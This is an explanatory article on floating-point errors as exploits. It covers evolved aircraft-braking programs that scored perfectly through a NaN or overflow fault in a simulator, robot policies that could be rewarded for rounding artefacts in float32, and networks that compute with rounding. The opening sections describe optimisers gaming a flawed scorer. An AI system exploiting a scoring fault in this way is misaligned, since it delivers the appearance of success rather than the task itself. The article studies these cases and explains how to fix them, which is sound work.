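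The two accounts of the exploit disagree. According to the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues, which Feldt co-authored, evolution almost immediately produced nearly perfect programs, even for heavy bombers. In this account, the programs created forces so large that the calculation overflowed and "rolled over" to zero, so the simulator registered no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

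In the earlier account, from the doctoral thesis *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, Feldt (2002) reports that the programs returned NaN, the "not a number" value, in a specific state of the simulation. The simulator mishandled this value, and the programs appeared to reach their goal without expending any energy. Soon every program in the population used the trick. Feldt found the fault by tracing one of the simulated landings.

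The 2018 account calls the error a floating-point overflow, but only integers roll over, and they rarely roll over to zero. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 gives exactly 0, but 65,537 × 65,537 gives 131,073. Evolution could conceivably have found the rare combinations that give zero. A floating-point overflow gives infinity, which can also lead to zero through a later division.

Another difficulty with the 2018 story is that zero force would not stop the aircraft. Under the scoring rule that Feldt published in 1998, an aircraft that runs past 335 metres incurs at least 80% of the maximum penalty for that failure, and more if it is still moving. A perfect score therefore requires the simulator to record that the aircraft stopped without strain. The story could still be right if the simulator calculated stress separately from braking, or if it used a different scoring rule at the time.

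NaN could explain both parts of the result, because "greater than" and "less than" comparisons are always false when either side is NaN. A simulator might continue while the speed is greater than zero and record a failure if the force is greater than its limit. A program could brake gently until the aircraft neared the target distance and then return NaN, which would spread from the pressure to the force and the speed. Both comparisons would then be false, so the simulation would end without recording a failure. This is only a reconstruction, but it fits Feldt's description of a trick that worked in a specific state and used no energy.

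The accounts may also describe different parts of one event. Feldt's programs could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and some could use the exponential function. An overflow in these operations could have led to NaN in a later step. Feldt says in a later paper, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, that the simulator was ported from C to Java. Converting NaN to an integer gives 0 in Java, whereas the result is undefined in C. If the simulator made such a conversion, the port could have turned a NaN pressure into a zero.

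The cause remains uncertain, but the thesis deserves more weight because Feldt wrote it only a few years after the experiment and it names a specific value that could have produced the result. Both accounts make the brake a case of exploited arithmetic, but not of rounding. The simulator's clock added no rounding error either, because it advanced in steps of 62.5 milliseconds, or one sixteenth of a second, which binary floating point can store exactly.

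The fault is easy to fix once someone knows about it. The simulator can reject any pressure that is infinite, NaN or outside the range of the real brake. It can also check that the force is less than or equal to the limit before accepting a landing. NaN fails this check, but it would pass one that only rejects forces above the limit.

The fault had probably gone by the time of the published experiments. Feldt tested 80 evolved programs on 10,000 simulated landings each, and the best failed 392 times and the worst 3,609. The task was difficult even for the best programs, so none of them had a trick that always worked. The same paper warns that the environment used for scoring must be free from errors, since a fault there affects every program that evolves in it.

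### Exact arithmetic with the wrong result

A simulation can go wrong even if no operation rounds or overflows. The doubling map, a simple chaotic system, repeatedly doubles a number and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.7, it gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0.4 again. But most starting points never settle into a cycle, and their values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

In float64 the map always ends at zero. Every float64 number from 0.5 up to 1 can be written as

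x = k / 2⁵³,

where k is a whole number. Doubling x removes one factor of 2 from the denominator, and dropping the whole part leaves the denominator alone. After n steps the value is therefore some whole number divided by 2⁵³⁻ⁿ. After 53 steps the denominator is 1, so the value is a whole number, and dropping its whole part leaves 0. Zero doubled is zero, so the system stays there.

Neither operation causes rounding, since doubling only raises the exponent by one and subtracting 1 is exact. In binary, each step shifts the digits one place to the left and discards the first. A typical real number has infinitely many digits to shift in from the right, but a float64 number has at most 53 significant digits, so the computer fills the empty places with zeros.

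Smaller starting points take slightly longer to reach zero. The number 0.1 should cycle endlessly through 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Instead, its float64 version reaches zero after 55 steps and its float32 version after 27, so higher precision delays this but does not prevent it.

A search could exploit this. Suppose the task is to design a controller that brings x to zero with as few pushes as possible, and the score depends on the state after 100 steps. A controller that never pushes gets a perfect score from any float64 start between 0.5 and 1. If the starting point were drawn at random from the real numbers, the same controller would have no chance of reaching zero. Checking each operation for rounding error would not reveal the problem, because the error lies in which starting points the format allows.

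In *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems on Digital Computers* (2019), Bruce Boghosian, Peter Coveney and Hongyan Wang studied a family of such maps, replacing the factor 2 with other numbers and comparing the long-run averages from floating-point simulations with the exact values. For even whole numbers, the long-run behaviour was completely wrong. For factors that are not whole numbers, the averages could be off by as much as 14%. Odd whole numbers gave better results, but the errors were still about a hundred times larger than expected from rounding alone. Higher precision did not fix the problem.

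It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary physics simulators. Most of them round at nearly every step, which adds new low-order digits and prevents the sudden collapse seen in the doubling map. But a deterministic program with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, and its cycle may not represent the behaviour of the real system. To test whether this matters for a given simulator, researchers have to compare distributions of results, since individual chaotic trajectories will differ anyway.

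### Float32 on graphics processors

These questions matter more in practice now that robotics researchers train many policies on graphics processors, usually in float32. MuJoCo defaults to float64 on ordinary processors, while MJX, its version for graphics processors and similar chips, defaults to float32. The main reason is speed, since float64 arithmetic runs at one sixty-fourth the speed of float32 on many gaming cards.

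Some simulators train thousands of copies of a robot at once. Suppose one places 4,096 copies in a square grid, 4 metres apart, in a shared coordinate system centred on the origin. The outermost robots are about 126 metres from the origin along each axis, and the innermost are 2 metres from it. The gap between adjacent float32 values is 32 times larger at 126 metres than at 2 metres. This hardly matters for a robot walking at 1 metre per second, because with 4-millisecond time steps the rounding changes its speed by less than 0.1%.

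Slow movements are more vulnerable to rounding. An object slipping through a robot's fingers at 0.9 millimetres per second should move 3.6 micrometres per step. At 126 metres from the origin, that is less than half the spacing between adjacent floating-point values, so the object stays in place and the grip looks perfect. At 2 metres, it slips at nearly the right speed. A policy that learned from the outermost copies could be rewarded for a grip that doesn't hold. Storing positions relative to each robot's own place in the grid would remove this difference.

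Low gravity causes a similar problem for velocities. On Phobos, a small moon of Mars, gravity is about 0.0057 metres per second squared. With steps of a hundred-thousandth of a second, gravity should slow a rising stone by 0.000000057 metres per second per step. If the stone rises at 1.5 metres per second, that change is just under half the float32 spacing, so a simulator that adds it directly to the stored velocity rounds it away and never slows the stone. On Earth the change would be about 1,700 times larger, and the same program would work well.

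These calculations show where float32 could give a policy an advantage, but the direct evidence that trained policies exploit it is much weaker than the evidence that they exploit contact errors. A drop in performance when a policy moves from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo doesn't show that precision is the cause, because the two simulators also handle contacts differently. A fair comparison would run the same policy in the same simulator, with the same time step, in both float32 and float64.

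Graphics processors also make some rounding errors harder to exploit, because they can add the terms of a long sum in a different order on each run. When the order varies, a policy can't rely on a particular pattern in the last digits. Errors that don't depend on the order, such as an object never slipping or a stone never slowing down, recur in every run, so training can consistently reward a policy for exploiting them.

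## Networks that compute with rounding error

Floating-point errors inflated the scores of the simulated robots and creatures, but inside a neural network they can perform useful computation. In two experiments, these errors allowed networks that should have been too simple for the task to recognise handwritten digits, including digits that were not in the training data. The designers wanted these effects, but they are still numerical exploits because the accuracy depends on the errors.

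### Why linear layers collapse

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, called a bias, to each result. It then usually applies an activation function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without an activation function, a layer turns its input x into Wx + b, where W is the matrix of weights and b the list of biases. Two such layers in a row compute

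W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The right-hand side is a single layer with weights W₂W₁ and biases W₂b₁ + b₂. Any further layers merge in the same way, so in exact arithmetic a stack of linear layers can compute no more than a single layer can.

A single linear layer can't compute some simple functions, such as "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For any function f(x, y) = ax + by + c, the sums f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) and f(0, 1) + f(1, 0) both equal a + b + 2c, but for XOR the first sum would have to be 0 and the second 2.

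Merging two linear layers into one relies on the associative and distributive laws, and floating-point arithmetic breaks both. The computer rounds the first layer's output before passing it to the second, so the two layers no longer give exactly the same answers as the merged one. In float32 the difference is usually tiny, and the network remains linear for practical purposes. Making the errors useful requires enlarging them, for example by moving the calculation close to zero, where flush to zero replaces very small values with zero, or by using a coarse format and letting many roundings accumulate.

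Flush to zero is enough for XOR. Let m be the smallest normal float32 number, 2⁻¹²⁶, and let the first layer compute two values:

p = (x + y) × m

q = ½(x + y) × m

The second layer computes (p − 2q)/m. In exact arithmetic, p is always twice q, so the output is always 0. But if exactly one input is 1, q is half of m and the computer replaces it with 0, while p equals m and stays unchanged, so the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, p and q both stay unchanged and the output is 0, as XOR requires.

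### A threshold made from flush to zero

Jakob Foerster, who wrote the OpenAI post on linear networks, used the same effect on a larger problem, classifying the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of small grey images. Foerster's network has no activation functions. It passes the 784 pixel values of an image through two hidden layers of 512 units each and produces ten outputs, one per digit.

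The network divides the first layer's results and the later biases by 2¹²⁵, then multiplies the final outputs by 2¹²⁵. In exact arithmetic these steps cancel, leaving an ordinary linear network.

In float32 they don't cancel. A first-layer sum s becomes s/2¹²⁵, which equals 2s × m. If s lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the result is smaller in magnitude than m. Foerster used Google's TensorFlow library, which at the time flushed such results to zero in every operation except matrix multiplication. Larger sums come through undamaged, because dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent. Each hidden unit in the first layer therefore behaves as if it had this activation function:

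output = s if |s| ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The second hidden layer and the final outputs get the same treatment when TensorFlow adds their biases.

The size of the factor determines how many sums the threshold deletes. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, Foerster's random starting weights produce first-layer sums that are typically about 0.5 in size, so the threshold deletes many but not all of them. A factor of 2¹⁰⁰ would keep nearly all of them, making the network almost perfectly linear. A factor of 2¹²⁷ would raise the threshold to 2 and delete nearly all of them at the start of training.

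Because these errors come from underflow and not from ordinary rounding, they are large enough to make a strong activation function.

### Evolution strategies

Most neural networks learn by backpropagation. The software works backwards from the error in the output through each operation, using the operation's derivative, or slope, to calculate how each weight should change. For division by 2¹²⁵, the software's rule gives the same slope everywhere. Backpropagation therefore treats Foerster's network as linear and ignores the threshold.

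Foerster instead used evolution strategies, which need only the network's score. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, describe the basic method. Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and biases, and f(θ) its score. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw N lists of random numbers, v₁ to v_N, from a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Score N variants of the network, with weights θ + σvᵢ, where σ sets the size of the changes.
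3. Multiply each list vᵢ by its variant's score, average the results and divide by σ.
4. Move θ a small distance in the direction of that average.

Changes that lead to higher scores count for more in the average, so the average points towards better weights. The scores come from running the network on the computer, so they reflect the effects of rounding and deleted values.

A single adjustable number shows the difference. Suppose the score is just the output of the threshold function above, and σ is 0.2. With a very large number of variants, the estimates are as follows:

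| Current value of s | True slope | Slope used by backpropagation | Estimate from evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

At 0.4 the function is flat, but about 31% of the variants land above the threshold, where their scores jump from 0 to more than 0.5. The method averages over this jump, so its estimate favours a larger s. Near 0 the estimated effect is almost zero. Backpropagation gives the same answer in all three places.

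The drawback is that this method needs many trials. In Sarkar and colleagues' largest experiment on training a language model from scratch, each update used about a million variants, and the run took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the backpropagation run they compared it with.

### The missing control

Foerster's linear network reached 94% accuracy on MNIST's training images and 92% on its test images when trained with backpropagation. With evolution strategies and the tiny activations, it reached more than 99% on the training images and 96.7% on the test images. Its mistakes on the 10,000 test images fell from about 800 to about 330.

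The OpenAI post attributes the improvement to the nonlinearity of float32 near zero, but the comparison changes both the training method and the scale of the activations. The missing control is the same network trained with evolution strategies at ordinary scale, with the factor of 2¹²⁵ replaced by 1. If that network stayed at about 92%, the improvement would be due to flush to zero, whereas if it reached 96%, the improvement would be due to the training method. A second check would be to run the finished weights with subnormal numbers enabled everywhere, which should remove the advantage.

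At the time, it was unclear how the two training methods were related. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) studied this in experiments, also on MNIST, in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Later theory gives little reason to expect evolution strategies to do better on a linear network. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, in large models and under mild conditions, the evolution strategies update approaches the ordinary gradient when the random changes are small enough.

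The flush-to-zero explanation is very likely right even without the control. A linear network can't do better than the best linear function of the pixels, however it is trained. Linear classifiers usually get about 92% on MNIST, which is what the network reached with backpropagation, and a training accuracy above 99% is far outside their range. The control would mainly show how much of the gain, if any, came from the training method.

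Foerster suggested trying the idea on recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and on language modelling. Eight years later he was a senior author of the paper by Sarkar and colleagues, who trained a recurrent language model. Their model stores its weights as 8-bit integers and has no separate activation functions, a choice they credit to the 2017 experiment. With the largest population, it scored 3.40 bits per byte of test text, where lower is better, compared with 3.58 for a float32 transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step.

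That model descends from Foerster's network, but it isn't evidence that rounding can support language modelling, because its nonlinearity comes mainly from clipping, which replaces any result outside the range −127 to 127 with the nearer limit. Clipping is a deliberate rule of the model's arithmetic and would be nonlinear even with perfect precision. The model also divides values by their average size and multiplies some of its internal signals together, and both operations are nonlinear.

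### Ordinary rounding in float16

Backpropagation could have trained Foerster's network if someone had given the software the true slope of the threshold. *GradIEEEnt half decent* (Tom 7, 2023) takes this approach with a different kind of error. Tom 7 is the pen name of the computer scientist Tom Murphy VII. The paper appeared at SIGBOVIK, a conference for comic research, but its experiments are real. Murphy aimed to build a working activation function using only float16 additions and multiplications by constants, which in exact arithmetic can only produce a straight line.

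The simplest candidate is x + 128 − 128. Between 128 and 256, float16 numbers are 0.125 apart, and between 64 and 128 they are 0.0625 apart. Take two inputs of the same size:

- For 0.3, the sum 128.3 rounds to 128.25, and subtracting 128 leaves 0.25.
- For −0.3, the sum 127.7 rounds to 127.6875, and subtracting 128 leaves −0.3125.

The result is a staircase with steps twice as wide on the positive side as on the negative. This function is nonlinear, but it is hard to train with. Each step is flat, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation cannot use it to adjust the weights.

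Tom 7 got a better function, called grad1, by multiplying the input 500 times by 1 − 1/2048, the largest float16 number below 1. A final multiplication by 1.3232421875 brings an input of 1 back to 1. In exact arithmetic, these steps would multiply the input by about 1.0365.

The float16 result follows from the spacing between float16 numbers. Each multiplication should reduce a positive x by x/2048. For any normal float16 number, that is more than half the spacing but less than all of it, except at a power of two, where it equals the smaller spacing just below. Either way, the result is the next float16 number down. So x moves down by one float16 number each time, rather than shrinking in proportion to its size. The step size stays constant until x passes a power of two, when it halves.

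If x starts at 1, each of the 500 multiplications subtracts 1/2048, which leaves 0.755859375. The exact answer is about 0.783. If x starts at 0.6, it takes about 205 multiplications to fall to 0.5. The other 295 subtract only 1/4096 each, so x ends near 0.428 instead of 0.470.

After the final rescaling, grad1 has a slope of about 1.32 for inputs between 0.744 and 1, and about 0.66 between 0.5 and 0.744. The same pattern repeats at half the size between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on towards zero. Negative inputs give a mirror image. Unlike the staircase, this zigzag has a useful slope everywhere, apart from steps too fine to matter.

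Backpropagation still needed the slope of grad1. Float16 has only 65,536 bit patterns, so Tom 7 calculated grad1 for all of them and stored the results in a 131,072-byte table. A program then measured the slope from the table and smoothed it so that the finest steps wouldn't appear as slopes of zero. It stored the slopes in a second table indexed by the function's output because the training software keeps each unit's output but not its input.

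During training, the software rounded to float16 after every operation in the forward pass but kept the weights and error signals in float32. An earlier attempt to do everything in float16 worked badly. The finished network can run without the tables by doing 501 real multiplications, which give the same answer more slowly.

### Flattening the networks

Tom 7 trained networks on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories), and on chess positions, where the network had to predict the evaluation of Stockfish, a strong chess program. For each task, he kept the layout and starting weights the same and changed only the activation function. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, shows what a truly linear network can do. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.1 and leaves other inputs unchanged, is a conventional choice.

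The paper also "flattened" each grad1 network by merging its trained layers into one, as in the equation for W₂W₁. This is possible because grad1 only multiplies by 1.0365 in exact arithmetic. The flattened network computes what the trained weights would compute without rounding.

| Task | grad1 | Identity | grad1, flattened | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.29% | 81.96% | 39.19% | 99.39% |
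| CIFAR-10 | 53.56% | 41.07% | 30.58% | 73.11% |
| Chess evaluation | 78.92% | 75.98% | 58.19% | 78.17% |

The chess figures are the share of about 100,000 new positions in which the network and Stockfish agreed on who was ahead. On this task grad1 scored higher than leaky ReLU, but by less than a percentage point, and there is only one figure for each function.

Flattening, which Foerster's experiment did not include, tests directly for reliance on rounding. The weights are the same before and after, and the two networks are equal in exact arithmetic, so the fall from 97.29% to 39.19% on MNIST must come from the removal of rounding. Flattening itself did no damage, since when Tom 7 flattened the identity networks, accuracy went from 81.96% to 81.98% on MNIST and from 41.07% to 41.04% on CIFAR-10, and it didn't change on chess.

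The 58-point fall reflects more than the loss of the nonlinearity because, as Tom 7 points out, the exact function is a poor fit to grad1. For an input of 1, grad1 returns 1 and the exact function returns 1.04. For 0.744, they return about 0.66 and 0.77. Flattening therefore straightens the zigzag but also raises every activation by between 4% and 17%. The weights had adapted to the lower values, and the mismatch compounds through the four hidden layers of the MNIST network. A straight line through the middle of the zigzag would be a fairer replacement and might well score above 39%.

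The comparison with the identity network avoids this problem, because that network learned its own weights for a straight line. It suggests a gain of 15 points on MNIST, 12 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on chess. But the MNIST baseline is weak, ten points below the 92% that Foerster's linear network got with backpropagation. The training images may explain part of the difference, since Tom 7 shifted them at random by up to two pixels and added noise, which makes the task harder for a linear network. The output layer may also contribute. Tom 7 acknowledges that softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities, would have suited the task better, but it would have made the linear networks nonlinear.

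Measured against 92%, the gain from grad1 on MNIST is about 5 points, close to the gain in Foerster's experiment. The CIFAR-10 baseline looks sounder, since linear classifiers usually get around 40% on those images. The weak MNIST baseline affects the estimate of how much rounding helped, but it doesn't undermine the claim that rounding helped, because no linear classifier comes near 97% on MNIST.

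The staircase function gives a different kind of evidence. Tom 7 also trained networks with x + 64 − 64, and told backpropagation that its slope was 1 everywhere, as if the steps didn't exist. The exact version of this function is x, which runs close to every step, so flattening doesn't distort the activations as it does with grad1. The results were mixed:

| Task | x + 64 − 64 | Flattened |
|---|---|---|
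| MNIST | 82.66% | 82.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.60% | 32.76% |
| Chess evaluation | 75.41% | 75.78% |

The paper's text describes the flattened version as worse in all cases, but on chess it was slightly better.

The CIFAR-10 network lost 11 points without its rounding, even though the slopes used in training left out the steps. Backpropagation calculates each update from the network's actual outputs, so the weights can still adapt to the rounding. The rounding also turns inputs very close to zero into exactly zero, like a small version of Foerster's threshold, and the weights may have come to depend on that.

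A network can depend on rounding without gaining much from it. The staircase network beat the identity network by only 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and did slightly worse on chess. It lost 11 points when the rounding was removed, mostly because it had adapted to the rounding.

### Networks that nobody set up to use rounding

Foerster moved the activations to the edge of the float32 range, and Tom 7 repeated a multiplication 500 times. Ordinary networks do neither, and because they have proper activation functions, rounding error is much less useful in them.

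Tom 7 suggests that deep networks "may make use of floating point roundoff internally". The identity networks and their flattened versions should give identical results, but two of the three pairs differ. The differences are too small to support his suggestion. They are 0.02 percentage points on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, or two and three images out of 10,000. One is a gain and the other a loss, as one would expect if rounding changed a few close classifications at random.

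*LAMP* (2026), a paper on running language models in mixed precision, observes that applications of deep networks don't seem to need very high accuracy. This is some indirect evidence that networks don't rely on rounding error, since a model that works about as well with different rounding errors probably doesn't depend on a particular pattern of them. Theory can't settle the matter, because the worst-case bounds on rounding error that the paper cites grow exponentially with the number of layers, which makes them too loose to rule out much.

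A model's failure at lower precision isn't evidence that it relied on the rounding errors it already had, either. Sarkar and colleagues converted a language model with 7 billion parameters to 8-bit integers, which added errors that the model couldn't tolerate. At first it couldn't solve any of the school mathematics problems in their test, but further training restored part of its ability.

To test whether a network relies on rounding error, researchers would have to reduce the error instead. They could run a network trained in bfloat16 with the same weights in float32 or float64. It should do worse if it relies on rounding, as grad1 did when flattened, and as well or slightly better if it merely tolerates it. A small drop in performance would need careful interpretation, because the staircase networks show that weights can adapt to rounding without gaining much from it.

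Another option is to randomise the errors with stochastic rounding. Each of grad1's 500 multiplications would then be right on average, so the zigzag would become nearly a straight line and most of the advantage should disappear. An ordinary network that computes with its activation functions should lose little. Tools for measuring numerical variability in deep learning, such as *Fuzzy PyTorch* (2026), could make such experiments practical on larger models.

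## What floating-point addition and multiplication can compute

Foerster and Tom 7 trained networks that used underflow and rounding to classify handwritten digits better than a linear network can. Recent theorems show that, with enough floating-point additions and multiplications, a network with no activation function can in principle reproduce any function of floating-point inputs between −1 and 1.

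### The theorem for exact arithmetic

The classical universal approximation theorem, from around 1990, applies to networks that compute exactly with real numbers. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to within any positive tolerance everywhere in that region, provided its activation function is not a polynomial.

This condition excludes networks with no activation function or, equivalently, the identity function. Their layers merge into one, so with a single input their graphs are always straight lines. The best straight-line approximation to |x| between −1 and 1 is the constant 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 at −1, 0 and 1. Other polynomial activation functions fail for a similar reason. For example, if the activation function squares its input, a network with one hidden layer can only compute quadratic functions.

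### The theorem for floating-point arithmetic

Hwang and colleagues proved a stronger result for floating-point networks. For any function f, even a discontinuous one, some network returns exactly f(x) rounded to the nearest floating-point number, at every floating-point input x between −1 and 1.

This is possible because there are finitely many inputs. Float16 has 30,721 different values from −1 to 1, so a rounded function of one input can be written as a list of 30,721 outputs. A network over the real numbers would have to match infinitely many outputs.

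The theorem covers formats with at least 5 exponent bits and between 4 and 2^(E−1) + 1 binary digits of precision, where E is the number of exponent bits. The upper limit is 17 digits for float16 and 129 for float32. All four formats in the table of common formats meet these conditions. The usual 8-bit formats do not, because one has only 4 exponent bits and the other has only 3 digits of precision, but the result still holds for them with ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

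The activation function must meet some mild conditions. It must be able to return zero and a value of moderate size, it must separate the inputs on either side of some point, and it must not be too steep. The identity function meets all of them, because rounding supplies the nonlinearity.

Rounding can also make an activation function less powerful. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows that cosine, which satisfies the conditions of the classical theorem, fails in floating point if the inputs cover a wide enough range. In float32, a range of about ±67 million is sufficient, because no cosine network can then give different outputs for 0 and the smallest positive number. To tell them apart, the first layer would have to multiply the tiny input by an enormous weight, but the same weight would make the largest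 inputs overflow, and the cosine of infinity is NaN. With a smaller weight, either adding the bias rounds away the difference or both values stay so close to zero that their cosines round to 1.

### A threshold from additions and multiplications

Two additions are enough to make a simple threshold. Between 1,024 and 2,048, float16 can store only whole numbers, so for an input x between 0 and 1,

(x + 1536) − 1536

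is 0 if x is at most 0.5, and 1 if x is larger. In exact arithmetic it would be x.

Outside that range, this function becomes a staircase. A threshold that works for every finite input needs more operations, and Hwang and colleagues build one using numbers close to zero. The smallest positive float16 number is ω = 2⁻²⁴. All float16 numbers are whole multiples of ω, and results near zero round to the nearest multiple, with ties going to the even one. The construction repeatedly adds ω and halves the result, then multiplies by 5/8.

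| Start | After one round | After two | After three | After multiplying by 5/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9ω | 5ω | 3ω | 2ω | ω |
| ω | ω | ω | ω | ω |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −9ω | −4ω | −2ω | 0 | 0 |

Adding ω to 0 and halving the result gives 0.5ω, which rounds back to 0. The same operations applied to ω give exactly ω. Repeating them shrinks every number above ω to 2ω, where it stays because 1.5ω rounds to 2ω. Multiplying by 5/8 then turns 2ω into 1.25ω, which rounds to ω, and leaves ω unchanged because 0.625ω also rounds to ω.

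The published proof omits this last multiplication and relies on the repeated rounds alone to bring every positive number to ω. This fails for 2ω, which the proof's formula leaves unchanged, but adding the multiplication repairs the proof.

In float16, 39 rounds are enough for any finite input. Two multiplications by 4,096 then turn ω into 1. Together, these 81 operations return 1 for every positive number and 0 for every other number, whereas in exact arithmetic their graph would be a straight line. The threshold depends on subnormal numbers, so with flush to zero the operations would return 0 for every input.

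### From a threshold to any function

Call this threshold s(x). To isolate one value z, let z⁻ be the next floating-point number below it, and compute

s(x − z⁻) − s(x − z).

If x equals z, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. If x is larger than z, both are 1, and if x is smaller, both are 0, so the result is 1 at z and 0 everywhere else. This works because, when subnormal numbers are enabled, the difference between two unequal floating-point numbers never rounds to zero.

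A network can store a function f as a lookup table. For every possible input z, it computes an indicator that is 1 if the actual input equals z and 0 otherwise. It multiplies each indicator by f(z) and adds the results. Only one indicator is nonzero, so the sum has no rounding error.

With several inputs, the network needs an indicator for each combination of values. It can build one by adding the indicators for the separate inputs and using another threshold to check that all of them are 1. In float16 this fails beyond 2,048 inputs because a sum of ones stops growing at 2,048. Hwang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the indicators in groups, over more layers.

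The full proof by Hwang and colleagues builds the function differently, so that interval arithmetic, the basis of many robustness certificates, also gives exact bounds for the network. A lookup table gives poor bounds. Suppose f is 2 at one input and 3 at another, and the interval contains both. The indicator for each input could be 0 or 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum between 0 and 5. Hwang and colleagues start from 0 and, for each possible output value that f(x) reaches, add the gap between that value and the one below it. Here the network adds 2 for both inputs, then another 1 where f is at least 3, and the bounds are exactly 2 and 3.

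### Programs without branches or loops

The same construction applies to programs that take a fixed number of finite floating-point inputs, always stop, and return finite or infinite numbers. These programs may use loops, branches and any floating-point operation. Hwang and colleagues prove that for each one, a fixed sequence of floating-point additions and multiplications, with constants but no branches or loops, can give the same outputs.

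For example, a program might halve its input until the result is below 1 and return the number of halvings. The number of loop iterations depends on the input, but float16 has only 63,487 finite values, so a table can list every answer, and additions and multiplications can reproduce the table. For a program with two float16 inputs, the table would need about 4 billion entries.

In exact arithmetic, additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials. No polynomial is 0 for every negative number and 1 for every positive one, so these operations could not implement even a single "if x is greater than 0".

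The result does not extend to infinite inputs. Adding to infinity or multiplying it never gives a finite number, so these operations can't reproduce a program that returns 1 for infinity and 0 for everything else. The result also doesn't make computation faster or help to decide whether a program stops, because whoever builds the table has to know the original program's answer for every input.

### Values and gradients together

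The slope that software reports for a network can differ from the slope of the function the network actually computes. Automatic differentiation, the method behind backpropagation, multiplies the slopes of the individual operations. For (x + 1536) − 1536, it returns 1 everywhere, even though the computed function is flat apart from a jump.

In May 2026, Park, Park and Hwang proved in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* that a network's outputs and the gradients returned by automatic differentiation can be almost independent. A designer can separately choose an output and a gradient for every input, and some seven-layer network will match both exactly.

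The proof adds two networks together. The first returns the chosen outputs but has a gradient of zero. Its small weights make the gradient underflow to zero in the backward pass, while its biases, which the backward pass doesn't use, preserve the values in the forward pass. The second network always outputs zero but has the chosen gradient. The slopes of its activation functions depend on the input, so the backward pass can produce the right gradient for each input.

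A network's output usually feeds into another function, such as a measure of its error. The backward calculation starts from the slope of that function, called the incoming gradient. The seven-layer theorem assumes the designer knows the incoming gradient for each input. A second theorem lets the incoming gradient vary freely, and the designer can choose which gradient the network returns for each incoming one. Exact arithmetic would not allow this, because doubling the incoming gradient would always double the result. The second theorem requires far more layers, 567 in float32.

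Both theorems have exceptions:

- If the incoming gradient is zero, the returned gradient must also be zero, because every product is zero.
- In the second theorem, reversing the sign of the incoming gradient must reverse the sign of the result, because rounding treats positive and negative numbers alike.
- The main results cover ReLU and five other common activation functions. The identity function can't work, because the backward calculation would multiply the same weights at every input and always turn the same incoming gradient into the same result.
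- Very large inputs fall outside the theorems. So do large incoming gradients for two of the activation functions, with a limit of about 2 million for tanh in float32.
- The stated numbers of layers apply to formats with at least 6 exponent bits. Float16 has 5 and needs more layers.

These gradients describe how the output changes with the input. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, which the theorems do not cover.

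Attackers often use input gradients to find small changes that fool a classifier. A network built this way could classify every image correctly while its computed gradient is zero everywhere, leaving such an attack no direction to follow. Park and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence. It would not stop a search that tries inputs and compares the scores, since the scores would still be accurate.

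### Size, training and the order of addition

Lookup tables grow quickly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if each can take any float16 value from −1 to 1, there are about 10³⁵¹⁸ possible images, so a network with one indicator for each could never be built. The proof about gradients also uses one indicator for every possible input.

However cleverly it is constructed, a network with a fixed layout needs nearly one float16 weight per possible input value to be able to compute every function. A single float16 input between −1 and 1 can take 30,721 values, and a function can give any of about 63,487 finite outputs for each, so there are about 63,487³⁰⁷²¹ functions. A network with n weights has at most 65,536ⁿ different settings, so it needs at least 30,000 weights to cover them all.

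Useful functions may need far fewer parameters, because they have structure that a network can exploit. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that, if the exponent has no limit, networks with ReLU or step activations need no more parameters under rounding than classical constructions use in exact arithmetic. The paper did not show the same for networks with identity activations, which get all their nonlinearity from rounding.

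The theorems also don't establish whether training would find such weights, because the proofs construct them from a function whose values are already known. The 81-operation threshold gives backpropagation no useful gradient, since the chain rule computes a slope of about 0.00002 at every input, including at the jump. Evolution strategies could detect the jump, but no theorem guarantees that they would find a working network. The trained digit classifiers are better evidence about what training can find. They also worked on new images, whereas a lookup table can't be expected to give sensible answers for inputs that its designer did not fill in.

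Changing the order of addition can break a computation that relies on rounding. The two-addition threshold works if the processor adds x and 1,536 first, but if it adds 1,536 and −1,536 first, they cancel and the result is x. Hwang and colleagues assume that every sum runs from left to right, but graphics processors often use other orders.

Park and colleagues, whose study rules out cosine, also prove that for any fixed rule about the order of addition, a four-layer network can represent every function over a wide range of inputs, even when its activation function is the identity. In float16, the inputs can be anything between −16,384 and 16,384. The network needs so few layers because a single layer can add long lists of constants, rounding after each addition. For several common activation functions, the theorem still holds if the software's version is off by up to ten times the spacing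 between floating-point numbers over part of its range. The largest error they measured in float32 was nine times the spacing, for the activation function GELU.

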